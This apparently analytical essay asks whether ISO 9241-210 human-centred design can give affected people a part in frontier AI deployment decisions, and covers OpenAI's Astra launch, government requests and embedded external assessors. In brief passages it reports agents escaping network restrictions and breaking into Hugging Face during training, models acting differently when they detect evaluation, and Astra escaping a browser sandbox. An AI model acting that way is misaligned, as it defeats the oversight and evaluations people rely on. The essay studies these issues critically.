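# ISO 9241-210 and frontier AI: can human-centred design give affected people a part in deployment decisions?

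## Human-centred design and frontier AI: the background

ISO 9241-210 is the international standard for human-centred design, an approach to developing interactive systems that focuses on how people use them and applies knowledge of human factors and usability. Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with the systems around them. A design team that follows the standard studies the people who will use a product, writes down what they need, designs something to meet those needs and evaluates the result from the users' point of view. If the result falls short, the team repeats part of the work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first version in 1999 with office software, automated banking and consumer products in mind.

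Suppose a company has built a general-purpose AI assistant that answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks on request, and plans to release it to several hundred million people. Some will ask it about their health, and others will use it because their employer chose it. Teachers who never use it will mark essays it wrote. The company has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. ISO 9241-210 already sets out a procedure for designing around users. Could that procedure also organise how users and other affected people take part in the decision?

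Releases on this scale already happen. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November, Adam Fry of OpenAI put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion users, up from one billion two months earlier, as Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026).

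### What an ISO standard is and who writes this one

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each member country, with a secretariat in Geneva. Its members are not government delegations, although some are part of their country's government. ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, an introduction for consumer representatives, defines a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that offers rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Consensus means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, but it does not require unanimity. National members nominate experts, who draft standards in technical committees, and the members then vote. When the first version of the human-centred design standard came out, publication needed the approval of at least 75% of the members voting.

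Technical committee 159, which has dealt with ergonomics since 1974, is responsible for this standard, and its subcommittee 4, on human-system interaction, prepared the text. Twenty-one countries took part in the subcommittee's work in 2022 and another eighteen observed, according to *U.S. Technical Advisory Group to ISO TC 159/SC4* (2022), a poster from HFES, the American ergonomics society. DIN, the German standards body, says the subcommittee covers the people who use and operate systems and also those "affected by them", and that its subjects include participative design methods. The field therefore covered affected people before anyone applied it to AI, though this remit doesn't give them a seat on the committee.

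ISO 9241-210 is voluntary and binds a company only where a law refers to it or a contract requires it. The usability consultant Bevan (2009) argued in *International Standards for Usability Should Be More Widely Used* that standards have the most effect in those two cases. Bevan also recorded that the related standard defining usability began in 1988 as a plan for reporting whether products were usable. A large American company threatened to get it rejected unless the drafters turned the requirements into guidelines. An AI company could adopt ISO 9241-210 and later drop it, and affected people would have no remedy under the standard itself.

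ISO's *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999), numbered ISO 13407, set out four principles and four activities, worded as guidance on what a project "should" do. ISO 9241-210 replaced it in March 2010 and turned some of the recommendations into requirements. The second edition followed in July 2019. The foreword to ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) describes it as a minor revision, with a clearer diagram, some added information on accessibility and editorial changes. ISO reviewed that edition in 2025 and confirmed it as current. The core of the procedure is more than 25 years old, and one example in the text still concerns a PDA, the pocket organiser that smartphones displaced. Its age alone does not disqualify it, since the procedure is not tied to any particular technology or development method. A working group of the subcommittee responsible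 for the standard is also still adding to the family. It began a self-assessment guide in June 2024 and had a new draft out in March 2026.

### Six principles and four activities

The purpose of the procedure is to make systems more usable. ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. India's national body adopted the whole 2019 text unaltered, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023), and its six principles come to this in plain words:

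1. Designers work from an explicit understanding of the users, their tasks and their surroundings, and take account of other people whom the product can affect.
2. Users are active throughout development, whether they help to design, supply information or try out proposals.
3. Evaluation from the user's perspective drives the design and refines it.
4. The team repeats its steps, because early versions rarely satisfy every need.
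5. The design covers the whole experience of using the product, including instructions, help, training and long-term use.
6. The team brings together different skills and viewpoints.

The principles describe how a team carries out four activities: describing the context of use (the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources and environment), specifying the user requirements, producing design solutions and evaluating them. The activities depend on one another, so a discovery in one can mean revisiting any of the others. A project can start with any of them. If passengers are already complaining about a machine, for instance, the team may begin by evaluating it.

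The standard covers vending machines, among other products, and a ticket machine is a simple example of the design cycle. Suppose a railway company wants to replace the machines at its stations. The design team starts with the context of use, watching passengers at the old machines and reading the help-desk records. It finds that commuters buy the same ticket every Monday and want to finish in seconds, while visitors do not know the fare zones. A passenger in a wheelchair cannot reach the top row of buttons, and low sun makes the screen unreadable at eight in the morning. ISO's definition of users includes people who support a system and people who use its output, so the technician who refills the paper and the inspector who reads the printed ticket are users too. The team also notes what can go wrong, such as a passenger buying the wrong ticket, who may then have to pay a fine.

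From this the team derives requirements that it can test later. These might be that nine in ten first-time visitors buy the correct ticket within two minutes without help, and that passengers can read the screen in direct sunlight. The specification should also include the railway's limit on queueing time, because it affects the people in the queue. Two of these requirements already conflict, because the explanations that help visitors also slow commuters down. The team has to settle the conflict and should record its reasons, so that people who work on the machine in five years can understand the choice.

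Design comes next, starting with paper sketches of the screens and a full-size cardboard model. These are cheap to make, and a team that has spent heavily on a detailed prototype grows reluctant to change it. The team also decides which tasks to give the machine and which to leave to the passenger, such as whether the machine should work out the cheapest fare or list the fares and let the passenger choose. The standard recommends involving representative users in such decisions.

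The team then evaluates the prototype by asking passengers to buy tickets with it themselves, since having them watch a demonstration would reveal little about whether they could manage alone. Usability experts may also inspect the design. Inspection is quicker and can cover more situations, but experts do not always find the problems that real passengers run into.

The next step depends on the fault. If visitors confuse two buttons that look alike, the requirements are still right and the designers redraw the screen. If visitors find every button but still buy the wrong ticket, because they know their destination and not its fare zone, a requirement was wrong. The team rewrites it so that passengers can buy by destination, and redesigns from there. If several of the people testing the prototype are buying for someone else, perhaps a child who will travel alone, the team has missed a whole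 group and must return to its description of the context of use. It weighs the cost of each change against the seriousness of the problem, and repeats the process until the machine meets the requirements. A trial at one station may follow, and a further check six months to a year after installation, when habits have formed and effects that a short test would miss have had time to appear.

Passengers do not decide at any point in the cycle whether the railway installs the machines. The railway decided that it needed new ones before the team began. The last evaluation tests whether the design meets the requirements, and the railway's managers decide what to do with the result. Few people would object to this for ticket machines. The managers' decision has higher stakes when the product is an AI assistant, which also differs from a ticket machine in ways that affect each of the four activities.

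### The model and the product

A frontier AI system is a product or service built on one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The model consists of a very large collection of numbers, produced by training, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text, using a procedure that repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In a second stage, post-training, they refine the model, for example by reinforcing the kinds of answer that people or other programs rate highly. By early 2026, developers were increasingly looking to post-training for improvements, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* noted in its account of an international review of the science. More than a hundred experts contributed to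 that review, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) introduced in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Developers shape an AI assistant's behaviour indirectly. They choose the training data, decide which answers to reinforce and write standing instructions that accompany each conversation, then test the model to see how it behaves. An engineer can find and change the rule that makes a ticket machine reject a bank card, but when an assistant gives the wrong dose for a medicine, there is no such line of code to correct. A correction aimed at one kind of answer can also change others unintentionally.

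People use a frontier model through a product, which a company builds by adding an app or website, standing instructions, tools such as web search, filters that block some requests or answers, rules about who may have an account, and staff who deal with complaints. Developers spread their safeguards across these layers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine measures in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. When the assistant refuses a request, the user usually cannot tell whether the model learned to refuse it or a separate filter blocked it, but the difference matters considerably to a design team that has to correct the refusal.

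One model can also be used in many products, such as a chat app, a programming tool and another firm's customer service line. And a company can replace the model in an existing product. The screen looks the same as before, but the tone and accuracy of the answers change, and so do the tasks the assistant will do.

ISO defines an interactive system as a combination of hardware, software, services or people that users interact with to achieve specific goals. An assistant fits that definition. A model alone is better understood as a component, although the distinction is less clear for a software developer who sends requests almost directly to the model through a programming interface. Human-centred design therefore applies clearly to the product and less clearly to the model inside it. Yet much of what users experience comes from choices that the company made in training. A team that joins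 the project when the model is complete can still change the screens, the instructions and the filters, and it can advise against release, but it comes late to the choices made in training. For an assistant, following the recommendation to start human-centred work at the earliest stage of a project would mean starting before training ends, and the model may later be used in products that no one has yet designed.

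### Varied users and behaviour that nobody can fully list

ISO defines usability for specified users with specified goals in a specified context. Consumer products have a dispersed public, and the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted suggests aiming such a product at groups with particular characteristics and involving users or suitable representatives of them. Ticket buyers differ in eyesight, language and patience, but nearly all of them want a ticket, whereas the users of a general-purpose assistant share no task. A nurse checks a dose, a student wants an essay finished, a programmer hands over an afternoon's work, and somebody who cannot sleep wants company. These users may need the assistant to behave in opposite ways. A frank and detailed answer about overdoses helps the nurse but could endanger another person who types the same words. The user population also changes during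 a project. ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months, so a description of users that was accurate when a project began may be badly out of date by the release.

The other complication is uncertainty about behaviour, which the standard also addresses only in part. Under the standard, a team repeats the design cycle because it cannot specify every detail of an interaction at the start, and many needs emerge only when people react to a proposed design. This works well for a ticket machine, which does what its builders programmed, apart from the odd fault, so the team mostly lacks knowledge about passengers. With a trained model, the team is also unsure what the system will do. According to heise online, general-purpose models in early 2026 could excel at complex work yet fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Success on a hard test was therefore poor evidence of success on an easy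 one, and a team could not safely assume that a few well-chosen tasks represented the rest.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* points out that some models can also distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A railway can rely on a laboratory test of a ticket machine before buying a thousand of them because the machine will work much the same way on the platform. An AI company that tests an assistant with users before release also needs the assistant to behave much the same way afterwards, and it has to find separate evidence of this if the model can detect evaluations.

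## What the standard requires and what it only recommends

Many people who cite ISO 9241-210 assume it requires developers to test with users. Bhat, Bui and Guo (2026), in *Look Before You Prompt, and After*, followed the standard's four activities to build a tool for writing software tutorials with a language model, and they describe the last activity as evaluating the design solutions "with users". *Challenges and Opportunities of the Human-Centered Design Approach*, a case study of a navigation aid for people with visual impairments, equates the same activity with usability testing and feedback. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) describes the process as emphasising repeated evaluation with real users, and *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) applies it to the whole life of an AI product, including deployment and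 use.

An AI company that adopts the standard has to plan, describe its users and evaluate its design. It can do the last two without meeting a single user, and the standard only recommends that it monitor the product after release. These accounts imply a stronger requirement, that the company plan, do research and evaluate with real users for as long as its assistant is available.

### Shall, should and can

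ISO 9241-210 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The drafting rules that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a requirement as a set of "objectively verifiable criteria" that an organisation must fulfil, without deviation, to claim conformance (ISO/IEC, 2021). A recommendation presents one course of action as particularly suitable but leaves others open. "Can" means only that something is possible. The committee behind ISO 9241-210 worked under an earlier edition of these rules but used the same verbs.

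Some of the 1999 recommendations later became requirements, including the plan and the four activities, but user involvement did not. For consumer products, ISO's 1999 text called it "essential" that users or suitable representatives take part, and the 2019 text calls it "important". If anything, the wording has become softer, but the change has no formal effect because neither word creates a requirement under the drafting rules.

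### What a developer has to do

The requirements begin with planning, in clause 6 of the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces. A developer has to plan human-centred design into every phase of the product's life: conception, analysis, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. The people planning the project have to consider how much human factors matter to it, by looking at the purpose of the product, the risks that poor usability could create and the conditions under which the team works. Their plan must then cover six things:

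- methods and resources for the four activities
- procedures for connecting this work with the rest of development
- the people responsible, and the skills and viewpoints they bring
- ways of passing findings to other designers, handling trade-offs and documenting results
- milestones
- a timetable with room for repetition, feedback and changes to the design

This plan must be part of the overall project plan, and the project must set aside time and resources for the work, including time to check the design against the user requirements. An AI lab that schedules its only user-centred evaluation for the day before a fixed launch date would struggle to show that it meets these rules, because it has left no time to change anything.

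Clause 7 makes the four activities compulsory and prescribes the contents of two documents. The description of the context of use must identify the user groups and other stakeholder groups, with their main goals and constraints in relation to the project. It must also cover the users' goals and relevant characteristics, the system's overall goals, the features of tasks that affect usability and accessibility, and the technical, physical, social and cultural environment. A description for a chat assistant therefore needs more than a list of popular questions.

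The other document is the specification of user requirements. It must state the intended context of use and include requirements that come from users' needs, from ergonomic knowledge and existing guidelines, and from any demands of the organisation that directly affect users. It must also contain measurable criteria for performance and satisfaction. The standard gives the example that 90% of a telephone system's intended users can divert a call to voice mail, but it does not require any particular level. An AI company could require that 90% of users notice when the assistant is unsure of an answer, or only 60%, and either criterion would satisfy this part of the standard. Clause 7.3.1 ties the whole statement of requirements to the "business objectives of the system" as well as to its context of use, so the company's commercial aims influence what counts as a user requirement.

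None of these clauses requires the developer to collect new information. Each activity "can use existing information", according to clause 7.1, and the standard describes gathering information about the current context as useful. The standard also doesn't require the product to pass its evaluation. The developer must evaluate it and leave time for changes, but using the results to improve the system is only recommended. A company whose plan left time for changes could find that its assistant fails half of the company's own criteria, release it the next week and still meet every requirement in the text.

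### What the standard only recommends

All six principles of human-centred design are recommendations, including the principle that users take part throughout design and development. Clause 5 states that a human-centred approach "should follow" them, and it never uses the word "shall". In Userfocus' *Why you shouldn't click the Back button*, usability consultant David Travis praised the principles as a manifesto for the profession and explained that the one on involvement is meant to bring users into every phase of design. The description fits, since the principles describe good practice and a developer can claim conformance without following them all.

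Practice also falls short of the principles. *Assessing the implementation of user-centred design standards on assistive technology* (Ortiz-Escobar, Chavarria and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 papers on devices and software for people with visual impairments with the standard's six principles. Twenty-one of the papers described their approach as user-centred, but only five cited ISO 9241-210 or its predecessor. The reviewers judged that users took part throughout in 15 projects and only in tests in eight. One might have expected more involvement than usual, since these were published research projects for people whose needs plainly differ from those of most designers. Yet involving users only at the end would not by itself have put any of the eight in breach of a requirement.

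Several other recommendations matter for AI. The standard requires developers to consider, in general terms, the risks of poor usability, but it only recommends that they identify possible harm to health and safety from users' tasks. It also recommends that they resolve conflicts between user requirements and document the reasons, monitor the product's use over the long term, and have the relevant stakeholders verify the requirements specification.

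After release, a developer must have a human-centred plan for the maintenance phase, but can leave out long-term monitoring if it discloses the omission. Under the standard, the four activities "can also be applied" to revisions, such as replacing the model inside a live product. They become compulsory if the replacement amounts to designing a new interactive system, but the standard contains no test for deciding when it does.

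### Evaluation without users

Clause 7.5.1 calls user-centred evaluation a "required activity" and defines it as evaluation based on the users' perspective. It also says that testing by users is not always practical or cost-effective at every stage. In that case developers should evaluate the design in other ways, such as modelling a task step by step or simulating it, and users "might not participate directly". Clause 7.5.3 lists two widely used approaches: user-based testing, in which users try the product, and inspection, in which experts check it against guidelines or requirements.

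The standard does not require testing with users, so a developer needs no exception to skip it. It states only that user-based testing "can be undertaken at any stage", and it counts inspection as user-centred evaluation in its own right. The drafters probably hoped developers would conclude that the exception for impractical testing covers individual stages and not whole projects. Testing with users may be impractical for an early sketch but quite practical for the finished assistant, and on this reading a developer that never tests with users has stretched the exception beyond its purpose.

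Clause 6.5 is a better basis for arguing that the standard requires contact with users. The project plan must include time for "the incorporation of user feedback", and it would make no sense to set aside time for feedback nobody intends to collect. But the clause doesn't specify how recent the feedback must be or how the developer should get it. A company with an earlier version on the market can use the complaints it already has, while one launching its first product would find it harder to meet the requirement without approaching anyone.

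The standard lists three weaknesses of inspection. Experts tend to notice obvious problems, their method may not scale to complex or novel interfaces, and the results become less reliable as the inspectors' knowledge and experience diverge from those of real users. All three apply to a general-purpose assistant. It has no fixed set of screens to check, and a usability expert who knows how language models work is a poor stand-in for a pensioner who believes the assistant looks up every answer. The requirements still permit a developer to rely on inspection alone for such a product, although the method suits it poorly.

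### Counting the requirements

Annex B contains a checklist of 105 rows for assessing a project, not counting headings and introductory lines. Thirty-one rows already have a Y in the applicability column, which marks them as requirements. Of these, 13 concern planning, 4 the activities themselves, 8 the context of use, 5 the requirements specification and 1 evaluation. The column is blank in the other 74 rows, including all 12 for the principles.

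The marks do not always match the wording. Clause 7.2.3 recommends describing the context of use in enough detail to support design, and both the clause and the checklist use "should", but its row has a Y. Clause 7.3.1 uses "shall" to require an explicit statement of user requirements, but its row has no Y. The line introducing the contents of the context-of-use description has a Y, as do the items below it, although the checklist treats similar lines elsewhere as headings. Removing 7.2.3 and the duplicate introductory line from the count and adding 7.3.1 gives 30 requirements.

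The checklist also contains smaller errors. One row refers to the activities described in clause 6, but they are in clause 7. Another places a recommendation to review the plan under clause 6.5, but such a review appears only in clause 6.4. The checklist omits a sentence in clause 7.5.4 stating that a mock-up of the interaction in a suitable context is "always necessary". ISO/IEC's drafting rules list "it is necessary" as an equivalent of "shall", so a strict reader might count this as a 31st requirement. But the sentence is in the clause on user-based testing, which suggests that it applies only to developers who run such tests.

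The annex is guidance and warns against using the checklist as a substitute for the standard, so the clauses should prevail where the checklist differs from them. None of the discrepancies creates a duty to involve users, but the mark on clause 7.2.3 could decide a dispute over whether a description of users is detailed enough.

### What a claim of conformance involves

Under clause 9, a developer that claims conformance must satisfy all the requirements, identify which recommendations apply to its project, explain why any others do not apply, and state whether it has followed those that do. A developer can therefore acknowledge that a recommendation applies, state that it did not follow it, and still conform.

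The clause requires developers to explain why they consider a recommendation inapplicable, but not why they did not follow one they consider applicable. Annex B partly fills this gap by recommending a brief note of the reasons for every row that the project fails. However, developers may use their own procedure instead of the annex, and the clause lets "the involved parties" negotiate the amount of detail.

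That phrase suits a bank buying a custom system, which can insist on seeing the completed checklist before it pays. The several hundred million people who might use a chat assistant do not negotiate with its developer, and clause 9 does not require the developer to publish anything or have an outsider check its claims. The Indian edition adds that products may qualify for the national standards mark under India's certification schemes. This would bring in an outside assessor, but those schemes are part of Indian law.

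ISO 9241-210 also deals with the process rather than the product, although under ISO/IEC's drafting rules, standards should generally test the finished product rather than set requirements for how a manufacturer makes it. A claim of conformance therefore means that a team planned, described, specified, designed and evaluated, but not that the resulting assistant is any good.

### A lab that relies on experts and old data

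Suppose a lab is preparing a new version of its chat assistant and decides not to recruit any users. It has conversation logs and complaints from the previous version, some market surveys and the published research. It hires five usability experts, who inspect the new version against guidelines and play the part of different users. The lab keeps careful records and leaves a month before launch for changes. It could fill in the 31 marked rows as follows.

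| Part of the standard | Marked rows | What the lab can show | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (clause 6) | 13 | A plan with named staff, milestones and a month for changes | The user feedback consists of complaints about an older version |
| The four activities (7.1) | 4 | A record of each activity | None |
| Context of use (7.2.2, 7.2.3) | 8 | A description based on logs, surveys and research | Logs reveal little about users' surroundings or about people who never use the assistant |
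| Requirements specification (7.3.3) | 5 | A document with measurable criteria | The experts cannot measure how many users would succeed |
| User-centred evaluation (7.5.1) | 1 | The experts' reports | None, since inspection is a recognised approach |

The lab has a good case for passing all 31. Its weakest point is the context of use. Conversation logs record what people typed, but often not their age, job or what they did with the answer. They contain nothing from a teacher who marks essays written with the assistant, yet the lab still has to identify the relevant stakeholder groups, which it can do from research and its own reasoning. An assessor who found the result superficial could cite the Y in the checklist to fail the lab under clause 7.2.3, and the lab could reply that the clause contains only a recommendation.

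A lab can meet the requirement to write down measurable criteria without having good evidence that its assistant satisfies them. For example, the specification might require that nine in ten users recognise when the assistant has invented a reference. Five experts can judge whether the on-screen warning is clear, but they cannot establish what proportion of users would recognise the invention.

To claim conformance, the lab must also disclose how it treated the recommendations. It would have to state that representative users did not help decide which tasks to give the assistant and which to leave to people, and that no outside stakeholders verified the specification. It might mark the recommendation that users carry out tasks with a prototype themselves as inapplicable because no users tested one. That reasoning is circular, but clause 9 doesn't specify how good a reason must be.

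The lab could even claim to have involved users actively, because Clause 5.3 counts "acting as a source of relevant data" as a form of active involvement and the lab holds a great deal of user data. An assessor ought to reject that claim, since people whose old conversations are analysed have done nothing active and may not know about the analysis. If the assessor accepted it, the lab's disclosure would conceal that nobody outside the company and its hired experts tried the new version, which is the most important fact about the project.

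### Before the cycle starts and after it ends

Clause 7.1 requires the four activities only "once the need for developing a system, product or service has been identified" and someone has decided to use human-centred development. The text does not specify who identifies the need or how. Someone has already decided to build the system before the process begins, as with the railway's ticket machines.

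The standard provides no step at which the team must reconsider whether the product is needed, and no outcome in which it recommends stopping. Translators who object to an automatic translation service could help to make its errors easier to spot, but the process gives them no occasion to argue that the company should not offer it. Clause 6.1 does include conception among the phases to plan for, and clause 6.5 recommends starting while the team is still forming the initial concept. Research at that stage could change a company's idea of what to build, and might convince it that nobody needs the product.

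No clause gives users or other stakeholders a vote on release. Clause 5.7 suggests that a design team may need the viewpoints of users and other stakeholder groups, or of people who can represent them, and it also lists corporate governance and marketing. The recommendation that stakeholders verify the specification comes closest to a right of approval, but it applies only to a document, and the standard sets no consequence if they refuse to approve it.

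Defenders of the standard can reply that it still comes close to a release test. Clause 5.4 recommends user-centred evaluation as part of a product's final acceptance, to confirm that the product meets the requirements. Clause 7.5.3 adds that the scope of this evaluation should depend on the risks of not meeting them. A ticket machine might need an afternoon with a few passengers, while an assistant that people consult about medicines would need far more. A company that followed both recommendations would have evidence from the users' perspective when it decided whether to release a product, and would have more of it when more could go wrong.

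This is the most useful material in the standard for decisions about release, and an AI company could build on it. But the evaluation can consist of inspection alone, and it measures the product against criteria the company chose. Acceptance also works differently for a mass-market assistant, because the company that makes the assistant also decides whether to accept it, whereas a railway buying ticket machines can refuse delivery. A regulator or a large customer could make the two recommendations obligatory through a law or a contract. It would still have to specify who judges the results and what happens if the assistant fails, because the standard leaves both open.

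## What a deployment decision is and who makes it

A deployment decision is a decision to release, restrict, change, withhold or withdraw an AI system, or to widen access to it. A railway that buys ticket machines makes a similar decision once, when it accepts them. An AI company makes such decisions repeatedly for the same model, as it lets a few customers try it, opens it to everyone, adds a tool, tightens a filter, swaps in a newer version and eventually switches the old one off. Affected people could have a part in any of these choices, and for somebody who relies on the assistant every day, the decision to switch it off may matter more than the decision to start the first trial.

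Some cases are hard to classify. Moving a button is ordinary design work, but replacing the model behind an unchanged screen is a deployment decision because users get a different system. Tightening a filter is also a deployment decision because it restricts access, even if the company calls it a bug fix. If managers learn of a serious fault, consider switching the model off and leave it running, they have made a deployment decision, although nobody outside sees any change. Letting a thousand employees use an unfinished model counts too, since it widens access.

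Training and internal testing fall outside the definition, but they can still harm outsiders. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount how these agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who want a say before an AI system can do damage may therefore have to ask for it before a release is up for discussion.

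### The kinds of decision

One of the six kinds of deployment decision below is whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If a company publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Otherwise, the company offers a hosted model, which runs on servers it controls.

| Decision | Who decides | Main evidence | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
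| Whether to release at all | The company, sometimes under government pressure | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards | Yes for a hosted model |
| To whom | The company, sometimes with a government | Risk of misuse, and what is known about each customer | Yes, though narrowing access cuts off existing users |
| With which functions and safeguards | The company; business customers set some options | Simulated attacks, and counts of legitimate requests blocked | Usually, and quickly |
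| Whether to publish the weights | The company | Tests of the model without its outer safeguards | No |
| When to change a running model | The company | Comparisons of versions, complaints | Yes, if it has kept the old version |
| When to withdraw it | The company, or a government that bars access | Incidents, costs, legal orders | Yes, if it has kept the weights |

The last column covers only the decision, not its effects. Switching off a hosted model does not undo what people did on its advice the week before. Withdrawing a model also has effects, as OpenAI found when it retired GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users.

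The table includes governments because one prompted the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, which makes these and the Claude models, responded by disabling both for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Global access to Fable returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Customers had no part in the withdrawal or in Fable's return.

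### Thresholds, tests and sign-off

Before a launch, a frontier lab usually consults its own safety framework, a published account of how it will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had one at the time. Most rest on an if-then rule: if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must have suitable safeguards in place before it goes further.

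The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends the safeguards.

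OpenAI used the upper level for the first time in 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

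Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that can stop it mid-task. The company then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to make Astra available soon, but to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and later to other defenders.

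OpenAI wrote the threshold, organised the tests and decided what counted as sufficient. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the remaining 8.5% is tolerable depends on how well the other layers of protection work and how much risk the company will accept. The announcement describes the layers but gives no figure for acceptable risk, so an outsider who accepts every test result still cannot check the company's conclusion.

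OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop legitimate users' work, even work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT might have to review a paused action, while a task sent through the programming interface would simply stop, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. *Path to Astra* contains benchmark scores, expert attacks and tests of whether the model respects restrictions, but no trial of how people would cope with these interruptions. Human-centred design would have helped here with little effort, since even an inspection by usability experts could have examined what a user sees when a long task stops without an obvious reason.

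OpenAI promised further evidence in Astra's system card, the document on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with a model, and planned to issue the card at launch. By launch day, a company has already decided to deploy the model, but people who read the card can still criticise that decision and perhaps influence the next one.

### When a government asks

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview. Concern about cyberattacks prompted the request, which came out of talks with two White House offices.

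OpenAI complied but objected. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced a limited preview for trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. After more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

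Accounts differ on who made the decision. According to *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official denied that any such permission existed and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." The law supports the official, because an executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary scheme, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains that the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

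OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before the preview began, and a company in OpenAI's position would probably have felt pressure to agree. Decision power is the ability to change or block a decision, not just to be heard before it is made. The government had a good deal of this power in June.

A government can claim to act for people whom a cyberattack would harm, including those who never use AI. That claim has some merit, since no company is accountable to those people in the same way. However, the order provides for a classified process to decide which models are dangerous enough to review, so the public cannot see the criteria that officials apply on its behalf. The public also has no way to raise concerns outside national security.

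### Assessors without a veto

Labs also bring in outside experts. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to its claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. Such testing often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

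In November 2026 OpenAI tried a different arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations whose staff would work inside the company. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo was to send six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR was to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

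Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the pilot's terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access to several models and to selected internal tests, and take no payment. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

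Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but judged that it broke the promise, which seems fair. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

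Even full access would not give an outside assessor the power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, at most laboratories, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything." Transluce's route to the board committee comes closest to an exception because it lets the assessor reach directors without going through management, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

Assessment by outsiders may soon become routine. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December, the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The pledges remained voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan,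 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### Outside input in the frameworks

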